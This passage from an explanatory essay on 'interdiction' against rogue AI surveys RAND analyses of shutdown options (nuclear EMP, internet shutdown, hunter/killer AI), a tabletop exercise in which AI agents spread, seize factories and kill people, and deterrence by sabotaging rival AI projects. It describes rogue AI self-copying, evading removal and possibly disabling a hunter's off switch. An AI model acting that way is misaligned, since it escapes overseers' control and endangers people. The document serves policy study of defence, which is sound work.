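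This would require some control over who builds the strongest AI. Kokotajlo doesn't want one country or company to have it. He would like an international body to regulate AI, and to dominate only in the limited sense that the United Nations Security Council does. His team published a fuller account of its recommendations in July 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls that account "a road map for navigating the future".

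Noah Weinberger, a student of political science, saw a problem with using the Security Council itself, because each of its five permanent members can veto a resolution. Those members include the United States and China, the two countries leading the race that the treaty would have to restrain.

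## Proposals to stop a rogue AI directly

The treaty Kokotajlo wants is meant to keep a hostile AI from ever existing. Researchers at RAND have studied how the US government might shut one down worldwide if it got loose and began copying itself onto other people's computers. Other writers want states to act earlier, by threatening to sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects. Nobody has yet had to fight an AI that was spreading on its own, so the best measurements come from police action against websites that sell cyberattacks.

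### What an interdiction category would contain

An AI attacks using computers, electricity and network connections. Measures to cut off its access to these differ mostly in how much access everyone else would also lose.

| Measure | What the attacker loses | Who could do it | Who else suffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolating one machine | One computer | The machine's owner | Almost nobody |
| Seizing an attack-for-hire website | Customers and income | Police, with help from hosting companies | Very few people |
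| Cutting off a data center | Many computers at once | The operator or the power company | The data center's other customers |
| Releasing an AI that hunts the rogue one | Copies on infected machines | A government or an AI company | Owners of the machines where the two AIs fight |
| Sabotaging a rival state's AI project | The means of building the system | Spies, hackers or armed forces | The rival state, and anyone it retaliates against |
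| Shutting down the internet | Contact between copies | Governments and network operators together | Nearly everyone |
| Setting off nuclear weapons in space | Electronics and power over a wide area | A nuclear-armed state | Everyone in that area |

AISI did the first of these in July 2026, within an hour of noticing its agents' behavior. Like Buterin's pause on AI hardware, the last two fit the definition only loosely, because they also disable millions of bystanders' computers. They still belong here because their purpose is to stop one attacker.

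These measures are hard to sort by time because an attacker may be at several stages at once. Suppose a criminal uses a server to steal patient records from a hospital on Monday, starts guessing passwords at a clinic on Tuesday, and plans to attack a school on Wednesday. Police take the server offline on Tuesday afternoon. The shutdown is defense for the clinic, where the harmful use has begun but the harm hasn't, and avoidance for the school, where the harmful use hasn't begun. It is a remedy for the hospital if it keeps the criminal from selling the records, and otherwise it doesn't help the hospital.

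A takedown can therefore count as both a remedy for the last attack and avoidance for the next. It fits both categories only if the attacker would otherwise attack again, and such attackers are also the ones most worth stopping.

### What stopping a persistent attacker is worth

In the earlier hospital example, 200 attacks a year, each with a 5 percent chance of doing $2 million of damage, cost an expected $20 million. Suppose now that all 200 come from one rogue agent, which makes four attempts a day for 50 days. The formula becomes

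expected loss = attempts per day × days active × chance of harm per attempt × impact per harm

The expected loss is $400,000 a day (4 attempts × 5% × $2 million). If defenders stop the agent at the end of day 10, it has made 40 attempts, and the expected loss is $4 million instead of $20 million. The $16 million saved is all avoidance, because the shutdown prevents later attempts but does not undo the damage from the first 40. If the shutdown also let the hospitals recover half of that damage, it would save another $2 million as a remedy.

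Hardening targets reduces the savings from stopping the agent early. If better security halves the agent's chance of success, the expected loss falls to $200,000 a day, and stopping the agent on day 10 saves $8 million instead of $16 million. An agency that wants money for interdiction should therefore say how secure it assumes the targets to be.

Averages are a poor guide if a single success would be a catastrophe. At 5 percent per attempt, the chance that all of the first 40 attempts fail is

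0.95^40 = 13 percent

By day 10, there is an 87 percent chance that the catastrophe has already happened. To keep the risk below 10 percent, defenders would have to stop the agent after two attempts, or about half a day. They could instead make the targets 100 times harder to attack, which would keep the risk just below 10 percent over all 200 attempts even if nobody ever stopped the agent. If they could count on stopping it by day 10, making the targets 20 times harder would be enough.

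An agent that copies itself is harder to stop. If the number of copies doubles every ten days, it grows at a rate of

ln 2 ÷ 10 ≈ 0.07 per day

If defenders remove copies at a rate of *r* per copy per day, the number after *t* days is

starting number × e^((0.07 − r)t)

The table starts with 100 copies.

| Removal rate per copy per day | Copies after 50 days |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,200 |
| 0.05 | About 260 |
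| 0.07 | About 100 |
| 0.10 | About 20 |

If copies double every ten days, defenders have to remove more than about 7 percent of them each day, or roughly one in 15, to keep the number from growing. A single large sweep only delays the growth. If defenders delete 90 percent of the copies in one day and then stop, the agent is back to its old numbers in 33 days, or in little more than three if copies double every day.

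In the model, all copies are equally easy to find. In practice, defenders would probably find the badly hidden ones first, so the removal rate would fall over time.

### What police takedowns have achieved

Police have seen this kind of recovery after their own sweeps. A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack floods a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites known as booters sell these attacks for as little as a few dollars a month. Their customers include gamers trying to knock an opponent offline and teenagers trying to disrupt an online exam.

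Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Booting the Booters*, used decoy machines, which attackers mistake for useful relays, to count attacks. They estimated each week's expected number of attacks from the long-term trend and the season, then looked for drops after police action. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, used similar methods and more sources of data to study a larger operation by American, British and Dutch police.

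| Action | Fall in attacks | How long it lasted | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hacking forum closes its booter market, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
| Police seize Webstresser, the largest booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
| The FBI announces three arrests and seizes 15 web addresses, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
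| Police seize 49 web addresses, December 2022 | 20–40% | At most about 6 weeks | Vu and colleagues |
| Police seize 13 web addresses, May 2023 | No clear effect | – | Vu and colleagues |

The longest effect came when the forum's owner, after a phone call with an FBI agent, removed the section where booters advertised. This involved no seizure, but it made booters harder for customers to find. Interdiction can also provoke attackers. After the Webstresser seizure, attacks fell overall but rose by 146 percent against targets in the Netherlands, presumably in revenge against the Dutch police who had led the operation.

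In December 2022 police seized 48 booters, about half of those operating at the time. Twenty-five came back, half of them within 19 hours, usually under a nearly identical web address. All 11 of the booters seized the following May returned, typically in less than two days. Vu and colleagues warn that attacks often drop around Christmas anyway, so the December seizures may have had even less effect than they appear to have had.

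The police did lasting damage to individual businesses. The other 23 booters never returned, and those that did return had 80 to 90 percent fewer visitors than before. Total attacks still recovered, perhaps because customers moved to new booters or other methods.

If a takedown cut attacks on the hospitals by 32 percent for 10 weeks, it would prevent about 6 percent of the year's attacks, worth $1.2 million. Four such takedowns a year would prevent about a quarter if each worked as well as the first, but the weak results of May 2023 are a reason to doubt that. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* (2025) sets a modest goal of keeping the market from ever seeming stable and leaving it to the more committed criminals.

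Warnings may have been better value. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought search advertisements warning young people in the UK that DDoS attacks are illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped increasing while those on American targets kept rising. The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds, though its effect faded soon after the advertisements ended. The campaign was a form of avoidance through deterrence, and it worked on people who had not yet bought an attack.

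The lessons from booters may not carry over to a rogue AI, because advertisements won't deter it and police can't arrest it. A returning booter lost most of its visitors because they had moved on or become afraid, but a rogue AI has no customers to lose and could resume at full strength. On the other hand, a capable AI needs powerful computers, which are fewer and easier to monitor than the cheap website and attack capacity a booter needs.

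### Three last resorts

The police always knew which web addresses to seize, but *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, considers a much worse case, in which an AI has spread around the world and is about to threaten humanity or the survival of the US government. Vermeer looks for measures with global reach that the United States could take alone and at short notice. He therefore excludes cutting power to a single data center and any attempt to deter or persuade the AI.

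**An electromagnetic pulse.** A nuclear weapon that explodes in space produces a pulse that creates high voltages in wires on the ground. At its strongest, the pulse reaches 50,000 volts per meter, so a piece of exposed metal one centimeter long could pick up

50,000 volts per meter × 0.01 meters = 500 volts

An electromagnetic pulse could destroy small electronic components. But a windowless building with metal walls weakens the pulse tenfold, and large data centers may have comparable protection. Vermeer concludes that nobody can know how much damage a pulse would do without setting one off.

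Each weapon also covers a small area. The pulse stays above three-quarters of its full strength over only about 100,000 square kilometers, roughly the size of Iceland. Reaching a tenth of the world's land would take

15,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150 explosions

The nuclear detonations would have to be spaced out because the atmosphere needs time to recover after each one. They would look like a first strike to other nuclear powers, which might retaliate with their own weapons.

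The pulses would also cripple power grids and communications, which people would need to keep fighting. The attack would therefore make sense only if it disrupted the AI's plans more than it reduced humanity's chances of surviving them. An AI with shielded robots or good backups might recover before people did.

An **internet shutdown** would be meant to stop the AI from spreading and keep its copies from coordinating. Vermeer examines three ways to do it, all of which could be used together.

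One proposal is to interfere with the system that networks use to announce which addresses they can reach. If the biggest network companies all withdrew their announcements at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and a capable AI might set up its own routes.

Another proposal is to disable the directory that translates website names into numerical addresses. This directory is the easier target because twelve organizations run the 13 root servers at the top of it, and nine of them are based in the United States, with the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But many computers keep copies of the information, so most lookups would probably keep working for about a day. The AI could also use the numerical addresses directly, since the names exist mainly for people's convenience.

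Finally, engineers could physically disconnect the internet. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points, where networks connect to each other, and certain groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic. But there are more than a thousand exchange points, along with satellites and private cables, so Vermeer thinks it would be physically impossible to disconnect everything in time.

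Any of these would severely disrupt finance, public safety and infrastructure, and none would delete any copies of the AI. People would have to hunt the copies without the internet. In the model above, a shutdown lowers the growth rate but may also lower the removal rate. If it slowed the doubling time from 10 days to 40, defenders would need a removal rate of only 0.017 per day. A team that had been losing with a removal rate of 0.05 would now be winning even if that rate fell by half. If the rate fell to 0.01, the team would still lose, despite the disruption to the public.

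Vermeer also describes two kinds of specialized program for fighting a rogue AI. "Digital vermin" would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs, which would slow the growth in its copies. A "hunter/killer AI" would find the copies and delete them.

Both would have to break into machines that the rogue AI had already taken, and both might be hard to get rid of afterward. A built-in off switch would help, but the rogue AI might find it and use it. The hunter may also need as much freedom as its opponent to win, and its makers could then lose control of it too. The hunter's main advantage is that a government could give it entire data centers, while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power from many separate machines.

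Vermeer thinks these programs are more likely to work than the other two options, but stresses that they are highly speculative. Overall, he doubts that existing tools would be effective, so he emphasizes prevention and agreeing on plans with other countries in advance.

His pessimism applies to an AI that has already spread worldwide. If defenders can identify specific targets, he expects measures such as cutting power to a group of data centers to do less damage and carry less risk of retaliation. These narrower measures are best used early, while there are few copies of the AI.

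### When nobody knows who is attacking

Vermeer's paper assumes that the authorities already know what they are facing. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report that Vermeer co-wrote, describes an exercise called "Robot Insurgency" in which the authorities do not know this at first. RAND ran the exercise four times, beginning in spring 2025, with 50 players in all. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. They played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security.

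In the first half of the two-hour exercise, a huge cyberattack hits drones, robots, driverless cars, and water and power systems. The attack kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents outside anyone's control. The agents, whose goals are unknown, are spreading around the world and taking over factories.

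The players' preferred response depended heavily on whom they blamed.

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response | China's place in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and mobilize to head off Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired member |
| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop the spread | Essential partner |

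The players thought these responses were incompatible, because a government can't easily prepare to fight China while asking it for close technical cooperation. A wrong guess could therefore start a war or use up the time in which an AI could still be contained.

Waiting for certainty is also costly. In the hospital example, a week of investigation would cost $2.8 million if the attacks continued. The players therefore looked for "no-regret" measures, which would be worth taking whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening defenses for infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralize dangerous robots and vehicles.

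The players were willing to isolate a data center, which is a form of interdiction, without knowing who was behind the attack. Identifying the attacker matters for punishment, retaliation and diplomacy. Much of the argument that interdiction depends on attribution therefore applies only to its more aggressive forms.

Once the players knew they faced a rogue AI, they wanted to counterattack but weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also asked for a private channel to the Chinese government, quicker analysis of unfamiliar AI models and rules of engagement for fighting an AI. Some wanted to encourage citizens to destroy dangerous machines. Others objected that people might wreck equipment needed to end the crisis.

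Smith and colleagues ran the exercise to find out what decision-makers would want, so it can't show whether any of these measures would work. Players also get the answer after a week, which real investigators may not. Many players thought that once agents had spread as far as they do in the story, it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, by Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, describes similar exercises run by RAND. Governments depended on whatever information the AI's developer chose to share, and international negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis. Both problems are easier to fix beforehand, for example by making access to such information a condition of public contracts.

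### Threatening to sabotage rival projects

A state could also act before a dangerous AI exists. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that if one country made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals would have good reason to sabotage the project, because the country could either lose control of its AI and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else. The rivals might begin with covert operations to spoil the AI's training, then move on to open cyberattacks or even physical strikes on data centers.

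*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that the threat of sabotage alone will hold countries back. It calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already describes the situation between the leading AI powers. To keep the situation stable, the paper recommends that states make clear which steps would lead to which response, build data centers far from cities, and let rivals see more of what goes on inside them.

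An example with invented numbers shows how the threat might work. A country is considering a $200 billion project with a 50 percent chance of bringing in $1 trillion. The expected revenue is $500 billion, well above the cost, so the project is worthwhile. If the country expects sabotage to cut the chance of success to 10 percent, the expected revenue falls to $100 billion, below the cost, and it drops the project. This is deterrence by denial, though a threat to bomb a data center is also partly deterrence by punishment.

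Now suppose the country protects its computers so well that sabotage by hackers would cut the chance only to 40 percent. The project is worthwhile again, and its rivals must either accept it or threaten something worse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) raise this objection in *Against racing to AGI*. They argue that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, the threat would rest on missiles alone, a situation they consider dangerously unstable.

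The problem is awkward for Hendrycks and colleagues because they also want companies to protect their models' weights from terrorists and other thieves. Some of that security would presumably keep saboteurs out too. Hardening usually makes interdiction easier, but here it protects the project that others want to stop.

Rivals also need to know what to attack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that stability depends on each side being able to see and sabotage the other's projects, and suggests increasing both abilities if necessary. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of what it can do are often wrong. They worry that states that fear a shift in the balance of power will be quick to act in a crisis.

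Even fairly good intelligence could lead to many mistakes. Suppose one of a country's 100 large data centers houses a dangerous project. If a rival's spies recognize a dangerous project 90 percent of the time and wrongly suspect a harmless data center 5 percent of the time, they will raise on average 0.9 correct alarms and about 5 false ones. A rival that acted on every alarm would hit a harmless data center about five times out of six.

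Bernardi and colleagues would count this kind of sabotage as a capability-modifying intervention, because it changes which AI systems developers create. It is also interdiction, because it targets a particular project. A category for interdiction would therefore include both adaptive and non-adaptive measures. If the AI had already escaped, bombing the data center where its developers trained it would do little about copies elsewhere.

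### Should defenders prefer resilience?

Danielle Citron and Kristen Eichensehr, two American law professors, made a general case for resilience in *Resilience in a Digital Age* (2025). They use the word broadly to cover preparing for disruptions, withstanding them and recovering from them. Resilience helps against many threats, and a country can build it without having to change an adversary's behavior.

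Both points apply to AI, as the hospitals' backup generators show. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* extends the argument to superintelligence: if society could stop even a superintelligence from doing harm, it would be safe no matter who had built or controlled the system, and openly available models would no longer threaten human existence. Whether society could do this is very uncertain, as the dispute over *AI 2027* showed.

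The evidence on interdiction also somewhat favors resilience. Takedowns of booters, which are services that sell denial-of-service attacks, reduced attacks only for weeks, and the players in RAND's game most readily agreed on measures that didn't depend on who the attacker was. Mistaken interdiction can do great damage, since a needless strike on a data center could start a war.

But resilience alone leaves the attacker free to try again. In the example where a single success is catastrophic, being able to stop the agent by day 10 cut the hardening needed from 100-fold to 20-fold, which might determine whether enough hardening is possible. A successful shutdown also protects targets that nobody has hardened.

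Some authors recommend both. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) deals with AI agents that armed forces might build to carry out cyberattacks. It proposes political measures, defensive AI and backup systems that don't rely on computers. These backups would also make interdiction easier, because officials could disconnect a network without cutting off the services that depend on it.

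If interdiction is worth planning for, one could argue that it deserves its own category alongside avoidance, defense and remedy, mainly because it needs preparations that the others don't. Somebody has to decide who may order a data center offline, what evidence they need, how fast the operator must comply, and who compensates the other customers if the order was a mistake. The RAND players found that the United States had not worked through these questions, and planners who scatter interdiction across other headings could easily overlook them.

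Adding interdiction as a fourth category would also cause problems. Avoidance, defense and remedy are defined by when a measure acts, but interdiction is defined by what it acts on, so nearly every takedown would belong in two categories. In the example of the agent stopped on day 10, two offices could report the same $16 million, one as avoidance and the other as interdiction. The category would also group an engineer who disconnects a server with a president who orders nuclear explosions in space, although the two need entirely different authority and safeguards.

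It would be safer to keep the three kinds of adaptation and also label each measure by whether it acts on the target or the attacker. An official could then list every measure that needs legal powers over someone else's machines without changing any totals. The same label would work for measures outside adaptation, such as sabotage. Measures that act on the attacker would also need a record of how many bystanders they would cut off, because that number largely determines who should have the power to approve them.
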